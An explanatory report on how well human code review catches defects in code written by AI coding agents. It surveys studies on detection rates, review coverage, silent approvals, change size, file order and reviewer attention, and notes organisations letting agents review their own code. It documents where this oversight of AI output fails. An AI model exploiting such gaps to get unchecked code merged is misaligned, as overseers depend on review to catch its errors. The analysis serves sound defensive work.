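# Code review as a defence against AI-generated defects: what the evidence says

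## What code review is and what it is now asked to catch

Code review means having someone other than the author read a proposed change to a program before it is added to the rest of the code. It is routine at most large software companies and in many open-source projects, and developers have long said they do it mainly to find errors. A growing share of the code that reviewers read now comes from AI coding agents, programs based on large language models that write and edit code on instruction. Agents make mistakes, as programmers do, and many organisations rely on human reviewers to catch those mistakes before they affect customers.

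### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop decides to offer free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more. A programmer there copies the shop's code and edits the few lines that calculate the delivery fee. Her edit is only a proposal at this stage, a set of lines to add, remove or alter, and the website still runs on the old version. GitHub, the best-known site for hosting code, calls such a proposal a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The word "change" covers both.

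A developer submits her change through a review tool. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) described how this works at Microsoft, where more than 40,000 developers had used a tool called CodeFlow. The developer bundles the files she has changed, picks reviewers and writes a short message explaining what the change is for. The tool then emails the reviewers.

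Meanwhile a server runs the automated tests, which are small programs that feed the new code a known input and compare the result with the right answer. One test might check that a 60-dollar order has no fee, and another that a 40-dollar order has the usual five-dollar fee. If either test fails, the programmer has to fix her code. Passing both shows that the code handles the cases somebody thought to test, but nobody at this shop wrote a test for an order of exactly 50 dollars.

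The reviewer, often a colleague from the same team, opens the change and sees a list of the files, the author's message, and the code with the differences highlighted. He can comment on a line, for instance to ask whether a 50-dollar order should ship free. The author replies in the same thread, within seconds if both are at their desks and otherwise hours later. She may then revise and resubmit the code, which runs the tests again. A change may go through several such rounds or none.

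Once the reviewer has no more objections, he clicks a button to approve the change. The author then merges it, which adds her lines to the shared code from which the shop builds its next version. Many organisations configure their tools to refuse a merge without an approval, so review can block a change as well as prompt discussion of it. A defect that is still in the code when the change is merged is called an escaped defect, and it is left for later testing, monitoring or a customer to find.

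### From inspection meetings to a routine

Modern code review descends from inspection, a formal procedure that Michael Fagan of IBM set out in 1976. Several people with assigned roles studied the code in advance, then met to go through it line by line. Researchers later gathered a good deal of evidence that inspections find defects, but inspections were slow and required everyone to be free at the same time. Bacchelli and Bird cite Lawrence Votta's finding that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took from start to finish. Researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, noticed how much work people put in before and during the meetings and built an early tool, ICICLE, to reduce it. Many later review tools adopted its ideas. Open-source developers reviewed code by email instead of meeting. In the Apache project, reviews were small and frequent,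 and each contribution to a review was brief. Bacchelli and Bird define modern code review as informal, tool-based and regular.

Results from the inspection era come from reviewers who prepared and then met to discuss the code. It is unclear how far those results apply to a colleague who opens a change between two other tasks. Bacchelli and Bird began their study with this question.

### Two kinds of flaw

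A functional defect is a fault that makes the program behave wrongly. The shop's change contains one:

```python
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

This code charges nothing for delivery if the order total is greater than 50, and five dollars otherwise. The shop promised free delivery on orders of 50 dollars *or more*, so the second line should have read `>= 50`, "greater than or equal to". A customer who spends exactly 50 dollars pays a fee she does not owe. The code runs without an error message, and both of the shop's tests pass. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) needed realistic errors for an experiment on code review, so they planted faults of this type in Python files. Python accepts the faulty code, but the code computes the wrong thing because of a mistake such as a wrong variable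 or expression.

How much harm a defect does depends on where it is in the code. A one-character error costs the customer five dollars in this example, but a similar error in the code that decides who may open a medical record would be a security flaw, which also counts as a functional defect.

A maintainability issue is a flaw in structure, naming or documentation that leaves the program's behaviour as it was. Here is the same function with the arithmetic put right and a different problem:

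```python
def calc2(x):
    if x >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Every customer now pays the correct fee, but the names `calc2` and `x` are not descriptive, and the numbers 50 and 5 are unexplained. A programmer who has to raise the threshold to 60 next year will lose time finding this function and may well change the wrong 50 somewhere else. Some researchers call the same idea "evolvability". Programmers also speak of "code smells", and Khojah and colleagues planted several next to their faults, including badly named functions and unexplained numbers.

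Reviewers comment on both functional defects and flaws that only make code harder to maintain. A comment such as "please rename this" helps the next programmer but does not prevent a failure. An organisation that relies on review to stop an agent's mistakes from reaching its customers is mostly concerned with functional defects, so a long list of comments is weak evidence that review is giving it that protection.

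### When a change counts as reviewed

Review coverage is the fraction of changes that receive any review. It depends on who counts as a reviewer and what they must do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, and counts a change as reviewed only if a human other than the author filed at least one formal review. By that definition, roughly 80% of changes with no trace of AI use were reviewed.

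The rule has to specify a human reviewer because machines now write so many review comments. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and found that review bots had written about half of all the comments. An AI reviewer, meaning a language-model tool that comments on, approves or rejects changes, can bring a company's machine coverage close to 100% while human coverage falls. A coverage figure therefore means little unless readers know which of the two it measures.

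Even human coverage counts a two-second click the same as an hour of close reading. He et al. therefore distinguish substantive reviews, in which a human wrote at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a human approved the change without any comment. Before AI tools spread through the company and increased the volume of changes, 89% of changes received some human review. About 39% of all changes had a substantive review, and about 50% had a silent approval. So more than half of the changes that people reviewed carried no written sign that anyone had read them.

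Neither measure shows how carefully the reviewer read the code. A reviewer may read three correct lines closely and approve them without comment, while another may remark on a variable's name, skip the rest, and be counted as having done a substantive review. The split does give a rough upper limit on how much reading left evidence behind, and few companies have better records.

### How far organisations rely on it

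In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He was addressing cloud customers and did not explain how Google counts, so the percentage is best read as approximate. The engineers' approval is supposed to make the AI-generated code acceptable, but Pichai does not say how much of the code they read. An approval without comments would fit his description. Approval by the same engineer who had instructed the agent might also fit, in which case no second person need have looked at the code.

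Written policies often have the same gap. Khojah and colleagues observe that companies that let their developers use language models commonly require them to review and verify the resulting code, but do not specify how. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which only 14% said their organisation had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer and so has an interest in the finding, paid for it. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that "review is the only gate left", since product managers no longer ration what engineers build. This is an exaggeration, because automated tests are still in place, but many people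 who don't sell AI reviewers make the same assumption.

The case people mention most is Amazon's response to a run of outages in early 2026, but accounts of that response conflict. Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, relayed a Financial Times report that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had told staff of new guardrails, including a rule that more senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon publicly called reports of new approval requirements false, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools in any way and that none involved AI-written code.

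The sign-off rule therefore cannot serve as an example of a policy in force. There is better evidence that Treadwell, a senior executive, responded to a string of failures by planning more scrutiny before release, if CNBC's account is right. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which he wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" when deploying changes to the most critical parts of the shop. By Amazon's own account, the one AI-related incident happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Review covers proposed code, so a reviewer may never see an error of that sort.

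### Four conditions

Organisations could do all of this and still be right to treat review as one useful check among several. They would be right to treat it as the main safeguard against agents' errors only if four conditions hold. These conditions concern only mistakes; a fault that an author had deliberately concealed would be harder to catch.

1. **Reviewers find most serious defects when they look.** "Serious" here means functional defects with real consequences. If attentive reviewers miss a large part of these, making sure that somebody reads every change will not close the gap.
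2. **This ability carries over to agent-written changes**, that is, to changes whose code an AI agent mostly produced, whoever submitted them. Most of what researchers know about review comes from code that people wrote, and a reviewer's sense of where errors hide may rest on how people go wrong.
3. **Enough changes are really read.** An approval is a record that somebody clicked. The safeguard is the reading, and reading takes time that a growing number of changes has to share.
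4. **Whatever replaces human reading misses different defects.** Many organisations already hand part of the work to machines: 47% of the respondents in the survey that Kerner describes said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

The first and third conditions multiply. In a hypothetical example, reviewers find six in ten of the defects in the changes they read, and they read half of all changes. If defects are spread evenly across changes, review catches three in ten. Reading every change would raise that to six in ten, and going higher would require more skilled reviewing.

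The fourth condition is about what a second check adds. Suppose a human and an AI reviewer each miss 40 of every 100 defects. If their misses are unrelated, 16 defects get past both of them. If they miss exactly the same defects, all 40 get past, and the second reviewer catches nothing new. A dashboard that shows two green ticks beside every change looks the same in both cases. Researchers call the tendency to miss the same defects "correlated misses".

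## How many defects reviewers find

The first of the four conditions concerns the detection rate, the fraction of defects in a change that review finds. Companies rarely know this rate because nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real change. They do have records of review comments, so much of the research on review has measured comment share, the fraction of those comments that point to a defect. People often quote comment share as though it were a detection rate.

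Suppose reviewers write 100 comments in a week, and 15 of these each point to a different, genuine defect. If that week's changes contained 20 defects, the reviewers found 75% of them and missed five. If the changes contained 150 defects, they found 10% and missed 135. Comment share is 15% in both cases, so it doesn't measure the proportion of defects that reviewers find.

The share of comments about defects can also change while reviewers find the same number of defects. If the reviewers stop commenting on variable names, they might write 30 comments instead of 100, still including the 15 about defects. The defect share would rise from 15% to 50%, but the same number of defects would escape.

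### What reviewers comment on

The best-known figure for the share of review comments about defects comes from Microsoft, where Bacchelli and Bird compared what people expected of review with what they got. They contacted 100 randomly chosen employees who had each signed off 50 to 250 reviews, and sat with 17 of them, from 16 product teams, during a real review. They had each participant explain the work as if to a newcomer, and interviewed each one afterwards. They also surveyed managers and programmers, and received replies from 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both groups, 44% said finding defects was their main reason for doing reviews.

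The researchers randomly selected 200 discussion threads from the company's review tool and sorted the 570 comments by hand according to topic. The largest group, with 165 comments (29%), was code improvements, such as better readability or the removal of unused code. Only 78 comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about logic, typically a wrong condition or a case the author had overlooked. Six dealt with high-level problems and five with security.

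The sampling method affects the 14% figure. The sample included only threads with at least two comments, so it excluded any exchange in which a reviewer pointed out an error and the author fixed it without replying. The 14% is also a share of all comments in those threads, including questions and the author's answers, and many of these comments reported no flaw. Defects account for 32% of the 243 comments about either a defect or an improvement, which is a fairer figure to compare with other studies.

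*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified flaws instead of comments. It covered nine review meetings that Mäntylä observed at a company that makes engineering design software, and 23 reviews by students. The reviewers read the code beforehand and then met, which is closer to an inspection than to modern review. Of the flaws they found, 75% did not affect the program's visible behaviour.

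Other researchers have since repeated this as a 75:25 ratio of maintainability issues to functional defects, which is slightly off because some of the findings were false alarms. Without those, maintainability issues made up 77% of the findings at the company and 85% among the students, and functional defects made up the other 23% and 15%. False alarms can outnumber functional defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier study by Siy and Votta of 130 inspection sessions, in which 22% of the findings were false alarms and 18% were functional defects.

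In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) compared the code that programmers submitted for review with the code that reviewers accepted. They classified more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects, ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Counting review comments would have given a different result, because programmers made 10–22% of the changes without a comment asking for them, and 7–35% of comments led to no change.

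| Source | What the researchers counted | Share that was functional |
|---|---|---|
| Bacchelli and Bird | Comments on defects or improvements, Microsoft | 32% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Flaws found in company review meetings | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Flaws found in student reviews | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Alterations during review, two ConQAT samples | 19% and 25% |
| Beller and colleagues | Alterations during review, GROMACS | 31% |

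Between about one in seven and one in three of the flaws raised in review affected behaviour in every study, even though the studies cover different organisations, programming languages and ways of counting. If anything, these shares are slightly high, because Mäntylä and Lassenius and Beller's team counted doubtful cases as functional.

Functional defects may be scarcer by the time reviewers see the code. At the company Mäntylä observed, authors had tried out their features before the review meeting, and the students had also tested their code. Testing removes some functional defects but not bad names. A low share of functional defects could therefore come from good tests, inattentive reviewers or both.

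### The argument over 15%

Two years after the Microsoft study, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, of the same company, reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect and that at least half concern long-term maintainability. The paper is a short summary of a talk and does not describe the sample or the method of classifying comments. The text also makes a weaker claim than the title, that reviews "often do not find functionality issues that should block a code submission". Such reviews could still find many lesser defects.

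The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the 15% has no bearing on how many defects reviewers detect. It uses smoking as an analogy: only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, yet smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. Those percentages have different denominators, and so do the code review figure, which is a share of comments, and the detection rate, which is a share of defects.

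This objection is correct, and it also applies to Bacchelli and Bird's 14%. They considered whether the changes in their sample might have contained few real defects, but rejected the idea because their interviewees described reviewers who commented on easy targets, such as formatting, and missed real mistakes. One senior developer had seen people comment on formatting while overlooking security problems. These accounts are decent evidence that reviewers miss defects, because the interviewees were well placed to know, but nobody can calculate a rate from them.

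The blogger is less convincing in suggesting that more than half of the reviews in the Microsoft data would have included a comment about a defect if they had four comments each. If 15% of comments are about defects, four comments per review give an average of 0.6 defect comments. If these are spread at random, about 48% of reviews have at least one, and the figure reaches 60% only if no review has more than one. Either way, a reviewer who reports one defect may have missed others in the same change.

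The post also relies on figures from two books. According to one, review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a similar figure from Boehm and Basili, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. Boehm also co-wrote the book, so both figures may come from a single estimate. According to the other book, reviewers find roughly one defect for every ten minutes of reading, at least in the first hour of the day and at fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes. That yield is a good argument that review is worth the time, but it isn't a detection rate, since a reviewer can find six defects in an hour and miss 60 others.

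### Experiments with known defects

To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know how many defects the code contains. They plant defects or use code with known defects, then ask people to find them.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, did some of each. They recruited 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, and 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland. The four programs they used were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total, many of them mistakes the original programmers had made. One fault resembles the online shop's error. A program that maintained a database of references was supposed to index words longer than three letters, but it also indexed words of exactly three.

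Everyone used three techniques, each on a different program. For functional testing, they chose inputs based on the written specification, ran the program and checked the output. For structural testing, they chose inputs that would make the program execute every statement. For code reading, the technique closest to review, they did not run the program. They worked out what each small piece of it did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification.

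Code readers found 54% of the faults on average, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41%. The results for reading varied considerably between groups. Professionals averaged about half of the faults across the three techniques. Their rate for reading was 16 percentage points higher than the average for their two kinds of testing, which puts professional readers at about 60%. In the smaller student group, which had 13 people, readers found an average of three faults in programs that contained about nine.

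Professionals also found faults faster by reading code, at 3.3 an hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. NASA's summary of an experiment on the same three techniques, *A comparison of software verification techniques*, likewise ranks code reading as the most effective and the cheapest. This is good evidence for review, but professionals who read code still missed about 40% of the faults.

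Individual results varied widely. The standard deviation among code readers was 29 percentage points, and across the three techniques some people found every fault in a program while others found none. People were also unreliable judges of their own performance. The professionals believed on average that they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found about 50%. Code readers judged their performance more accurately than testers did, but an organisation should still be wary of treating a reviewer's confidence as a measure of how few faults remain in the code.

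The kind of fault also mattered. Readers found 71% of the faults in calculations, such as a wrong arithmetic operator. They found only about 43% of control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, and functional testers found more of these. Readers found a little under half of the faults in how one part of a program used another, while testers found less than a third. Readers found only 21% of the faults involving misused data structures, but this figure is uncertain because the experiment included only three such faults.

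The 54% figure seems more likely to overstate than understate what an ordinary reviewer catches in a modern review. The readers had a specification to check against, and their only task was to find faults. They also had plenty of time. Across all the techniques, the professionals spent an average of two and three-quarter hours on each program. Everyday reviewers seldom have these advantages. However, the programs had no explanatory comments, which Basili and Selby regarded as a worst case for readers, and none of the readers already knew the code.

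A second reviewer would raise the share of defects found from 54% to 79% if the two reviewers missed defects independently. Real pairs will usually find fewer, because reviewers tend to miss the same ones. In Basili and Selby's experiment, most readers found some faults and hardly any found others.

### Security flaws

A security flaw may be harder to notice than a wrong calculation, because the program still works correctly for every honest user. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) examined a type of flaw in which a program accepts outside input without checking that it is safe to use. Recognising this flaw takes no specialist knowledge. The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed a change of about 140 lines of Java to a system for managing employees' holidays.

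Each participant received one of two versions of the code. One was open to SQL injection because it inserted user input directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter query code that the database would execute. The other accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both flaws were visible in the code participants saw. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in each version to check whether participants who missed the security flaw were making an effort.

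Participants first reviewed the change without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and offered them another look. After this warning, 60 of the 146 still had not found it. The other 86 (59%) include people who found it only on the second attempt, so the detection rate in the first, ordinary review was lower than 59%. Participants were much more likely to find the SQL injection, which has a familiar pattern, than the unchecked quantity. A detection rate for security flaws in general would therefore depend heavily on which flaws the researchers planted.

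Each participant could find or miss only one vulnerability, so the experiment cannot show how consistent a given reviewer is. An earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring this. The researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so part of the difference between a "good" and a "bad" reviewer may be how readily each reports a problem.

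Braz and colleagues mention a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned potential security flaws. The objection to the 15% figure applies here too, because Chromium's reviewers may have had few such flaws to find.

### Defects that surface after release

Laboratory tasks are small and artificial, so fewer failures in real products where people review more would be more persuasive evidence. Several researchers have looked for this in project records. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites then-recent research as showing that parts of a program with high review coverage tend to need less fixing after release. It adds that the relationship between review and the introduction of bugs was still largely unexplored.

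The evidence on security is mixed. According to Braz and colleagues, a study of more than three thousand open-source projects concluded that review reduces security bugs, and other work found that having more reviews and more reviewers helps. A study of Chromium contradicted the finding about more reviews and reviewers.

These studies compare parts of a program that differ in more than how much review they received, and those differences can distort the results. In a hypothetical example, two components contain 100 defects each, and reviewers find 60% of the defects in any change they read. The team reviews every change to the first component, so 40 defects escape. It reviews only half of the changes to the second. If it picks that half at random, review catches 30% of the defects, as in the earlier example, and 70 escape. If it instead skips the trivial changes, which contain only ten of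 the 100 defects, 36 defects escape from the changes it reads and ten from the others, for a total of 46. A researcher who compared 46 with 40 would conclude that full coverage achieves little, although the reviewers were equally effective on both components.

The bias can also make review look more effective than it is. A careful team may review everything, test thoroughly and hire experienced programmers, and review will then seem to be the reason it has few failures. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors such as component size, but they seldom have a record of how careful a team is. Heavily used components also get more bug reports, whatever the quality of their code.

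Even the coverage figures may be unreliable. While looking for open-source projects to study, Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 that claimed to require review and found only two that actually required it.

Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, worked backward from known bugs instead. They studied a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and used an algorithm called SZZ to trace each bug to its origin. SZZ takes the lines that a programmer removed to fix a bug and finds the earlier change that last modified them. If reviewers had approved that earlier change, they had missed the bug. About 9% of the matches in this study were false. SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines, because there are no removed lines to trace. This matters because programmers often cause bugs by leaving something out, as in ten of the 34 faults in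 Basili and Selby's experiment.

At Mozilla, reviewers missed more bugs in changes they had commented on more. This is more plausibly because difficult changes attract both comments and bugs than because discussing a change makes it worse. According to teaching slides on the Mozilla paper, its statistical models, which included the size of a change and the people involved, explained only 12.8–17.3% of the variation, so most of what determines whether reviewers miss a bug was not in the data.

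Even a perfect field study would not give a detection rate. Researchers would know how many defects escaped review and later came to light, but not how many reviewers caught or how many remain unnoticed in the code. The association between review coverage and fewer failures suggests that review does some good in practice, but the experiments remain the only basis for estimating how much.

### How far the first condition holds

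| Kind of defect | Share that reviewers found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculations | 71% | Basili and Selby |
| Functional faults overall | 54%; about 60% among professionals | Basili and Selby |
| Wrong path through the program | About 43% | Basili and Selby |
| Misused data structures | 21%, from only three faults | Basili and Selby |
| Unchecked input (a security flaw) | Below 59% at first; 59% after a warning | Braz and colleagues |
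| Flaws in the overall design | No measured rate | |

One attentive reviewer probably finds about half of the functional defects in a small, self-contained piece of code. The rate may reach 60% or 70% for experienced reviewers or simple errors, and drop to 20% for faults that are hard to see. Reviewers probably find a smaller share of the defects in large changes, but none of these experiments tested code of more than a few hundred lines.

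There is less evidence on how many serious defects reviewers find. Basili and Selby counted a spelling mistake in an error message the same as a fault that made the program ignore valid records. None of these experiments weighted the results by how much harm a defect would do. The flaws that Braz and colleagues planted come closest to testing whether reviewers find serious defects, and four in ten participants missed them after being told to look. The evidence on design flaws is only indirect. Bacchelli and Bird found that six of 570 comments were about high-level problems, and concluded that reviewers rarely detect deep or subtle issues.

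The first condition is therefore at best half true. Reviewers find enough defects to make reading worthwhile, and in Basili and Selby's experiment reading compared well with testing. But only a generous interpretation of the evidence would suggest that reviewers find most of the serious defects. The six in ten assumed in the earlier example was somewhat optimistic. If reviewers find half of the functional defects in the changes they read, a company that reads only half of its changes merges three-quarters of its functional defects.

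## Why reviewers miss defects

Even in the favourable conditions of Basili and Selby's experiment, code readers missed almost half the faults. The clearest reason programmers give for finding review hard is that they struggle to understand the change.

### Understanding the change

To see that a line computes the wrong thing, a reviewer has to know what it should compute, which requires understanding the purpose of the change and how the surrounding code behaves. Bacchelli and Bird asked programmers at Microsoft how well they had to understand a change for each aim of review. The programmers said that finding defects required the most understanding, followed by suggesting alternative solutions, and that both required much more than code improvements such as better readability. This helps explain why reviewers comment so often on readability, since they can spot a badly named variable without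 working out whether the code is right.

Much of what reviewers need to know lies outside the change. In the same survey, 91% of programmers said that they take longer to review files they don't know. One pointed out that a small, unfamiliar change often requires reading much more code than it contains. The extra time may not be enough, as another respondent wrote of unknown code that "even then understanding isn't very deep". Most respondents (82%) said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly in its depth, including a better chance of finding subtle defects. Some interviewees admitted that they look for obvious bugs when reviewing code outside their own part.

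The author's description of the change is supposed to supply the information reviewers lack, but some interviewees said that descriptions had too little detail or omitted some of the changes. Reviewers also tried running the code or emailing the author, and between 20% and 40% of the time they talked to someone in person.

These are programmers' opinions about their own work, but Microsoft's records support them. Czerwonka and colleagues found that when reviewers were new to a part of the code, the code's authors judged only 33% of their comments useful. By a reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

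A useful comment need not be about a defect, though Greiler, one of Czerwonka's co-authors, said in a discussion published by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the comments developers valued most tended to be about functional problems, missing checks and the correct use of other code. Developers also choose who reviews their changes. They may invite helpful reviewers back, in which case some of the rise from 33% to 67% comes from selection rather than learning. Either way, a rule that "someone other than the author" must approve each change allows a reviewer who is unlikely to have much useful to say.

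### Size and fatigue

Reviewers of a large change have more to understand and more to read before their concentration fades. At Microsoft, the share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose, although Czerwonka and colleagues noticed the drop only in changes of 20 files or more. Czerwonka later called this threshold "more a rule of thumb than a precise limit".

In an experiment reported in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to an open-source program they had never worked on. All three changes contained planted defects. On average, participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

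The planted defects differed between changes, so the researchers also compared a single type, a function call with two inputs swapped. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found it. One of the large changes contained two defects of this type, and only 32% to 40% of readers found each one.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Everyone reviewed the small change first, but participants found the swapped inputs about as often whether they read that large change second or last. They did become less thorough, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and finding slightly fewer defects. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether large changes overload reviewers or just discourage them from making the effort. The time a person spent reviewing was the best predictor they had of how many defects that person found.

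Programmers also quote a limit in lines of code. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, writes that people can't concentrate well enough to review more than about 400 lines at a time. But Basili and Selby's readers and Braz's participants missed many defects in shorter code, and none of the experiments found a length at which detection drops sharply. Like the 20-file limit, the 400-line limit is reasonable advice for keeping changes short, but staying under it doesn't make a change safe.

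One large study appears to contradict the advice to keep changes small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes of two or more files in 182 GitHub projects, and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. It was for more than 60% of files from changes of two or three files, 35% from changes of ten files, and 59% from changes of more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context.

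Their measure of bugs is too rough to support a strong conclusion. They counted a file as defective if the next change to it included a bug fix, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmer's note. That fix might have had nothing to do with what the earlier reviewer saw. By this measure, 57% of files had an escaped defect, which is hard to believe. Baum's experiment is smaller, but it is better evidence on size because its researchers knew where the defects were.

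Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. This result doesn't depend on the bug measure, and it fits the idea that reviewers pay less attention to each file when a change contains more files.

### Where reviewers look

GitHub and most other review tools list the files in a change alphabetically. According to slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one on the list. Reviewers are therefore likely to be more tired when they read a file called `warehouse.py` than when they read one called `address.py`.

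Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects code review. Across 219,476 changes in 138 Java projects, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed and for test files, which tend to come last and attract little discussion. Fewer comments could mean fewer problems, so they also ran an experiment. They gave 106 participants a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

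One defect was almost identical to the online shop's. Customers were supposed to get a discount from membership level 2 upward, but the code checked for levels *greater than* 2. The defect was found by 34 of 56 participants (61%) when its file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The paper's headline figure, 64%, is the reduction in the odds of finding the defect, so it sounds larger than the 25-percentage-point drop in the detection rate.

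The other defect was a missing `break`, an instruction that stops the program from running on into the next case. Without it, the program charged British customers the wrong amount for shipping. Participants found this defect 52% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Position therefore affects whether reviewers find some defects, but one experiment with two defects can't show how many.

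Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. When asked afterwards about the discount defect, 73% said its position had not influenced whether they found it. In an earlier survey by Rahman's team, 64% of the 1,355 developers who answered were concerned or unsure about whether the default order makes them miss bugs, so developers seem readier to accept the risk in general than in their own case.

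Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention may fade over a long list of files, or that the first files may use up their working memory, the limited store that holds information while people use it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Baum and colleagues measured the working memory of 45 of their participants by asking them to remember letters while doing simple arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The correlation was modest (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and a good memory did not guarantee success with these defects. For all other defects, the correlation was practically zero. Choosing reviewers for their memory would therefore help an organisation little, though reducing how much they have to remember might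 help.

Placing related pieces of code next to each other is one way to do that. Baum and colleagues tested this too, and the results were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. They had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but had only 50, so the question is still open. This doesn't conflict with Fregnan's result, which concerns whether a file comes early or late, not which files are next to it.

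### What reviewers look for

Reviewers can read a defective line carefully and still miss the defect because they are checking for something else. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, found a clear case of this while testing whether an earlier reviewer's comments might bias the next reviewer. They expected people who saw a comment about one type of bug to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others. In their experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two changes, with or without an existing comment.

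In the first change, the comment pointed out a missing check for `null`, which in Java means there is no value. A program that tries to use `null` as a value will usually crash. Of the 21 participants who saw the comment, 13 found a second defect of the same type in the change, compared with only 2 of the 17 who saw no comment. Some of those who missed it said they don't usually check for `null` because they assume the rest of the program will supply a proper value.

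The comment in the second change was about a corner case, an unusual input that the code did not handle. Seeing the comment made no clear difference to whether participants found another corner-case defect. Ten of the 22 who saw it found one, compared with 8 of the 25 who did not see it. Reviewers normally look for corner cases, so they probably didn't need reminding.

Spadini and colleagues found no clear sign that the comments distracted reviewers from other defects, and concluded that a comment works as a helpful reminder. Their evidence against distraction is weaker than their evidence that comments work as reminders. In the first change, 14 of the 21 people who saw the comment about `null` found an unrelated defect, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it. The groups were too small to show whether this difference was real.

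The result for `null` is still striking because both groups saw the same code. The defect was not especially hard to see, since most people could find it once they had a reason to look.

### Checklists, strategies and warnings

A checklist could direct reviewers to defects they would otherwise overlook. Wurzel Gonçalves tested this with 70 participants, the Swiss research magazine Horizons reported. They reviewed simple and complex code with a plain checklist, a guided checklist with step-by-step instructions on what to check and where, or no checklist. The guided checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code. It did not make reviewers more efficient in a complex task, which she attributes to its interfering with each person's own approach. A checklist also doesn't provide an understanding of how the rest of the program works, which reviewers of complex code often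 lack.

Prescribed ways of reading have had similarly mixed results. Spadini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests. In the main code, they found the same number of defects but fewer maintainability issues. The new order seems to have redirected their attention without increasing it. Baum and colleagues describe a reading technique that Dunsmore's team designed for delocalised defects. It had no significant effect on the number of defects that reviewers found, although a later experiment by other researchers suggested that it made them more efficient.

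Many of Braz's participants missed the security flaw even after a general warning. The comment in Spadini's experiment was more specific and showed reviewers an example of what to look for. A specific prompt may well work better than a general one, but this is only a guess because the two experiments used different code and defects. A specific prompt also requires somebody to know which type of defect to expect.

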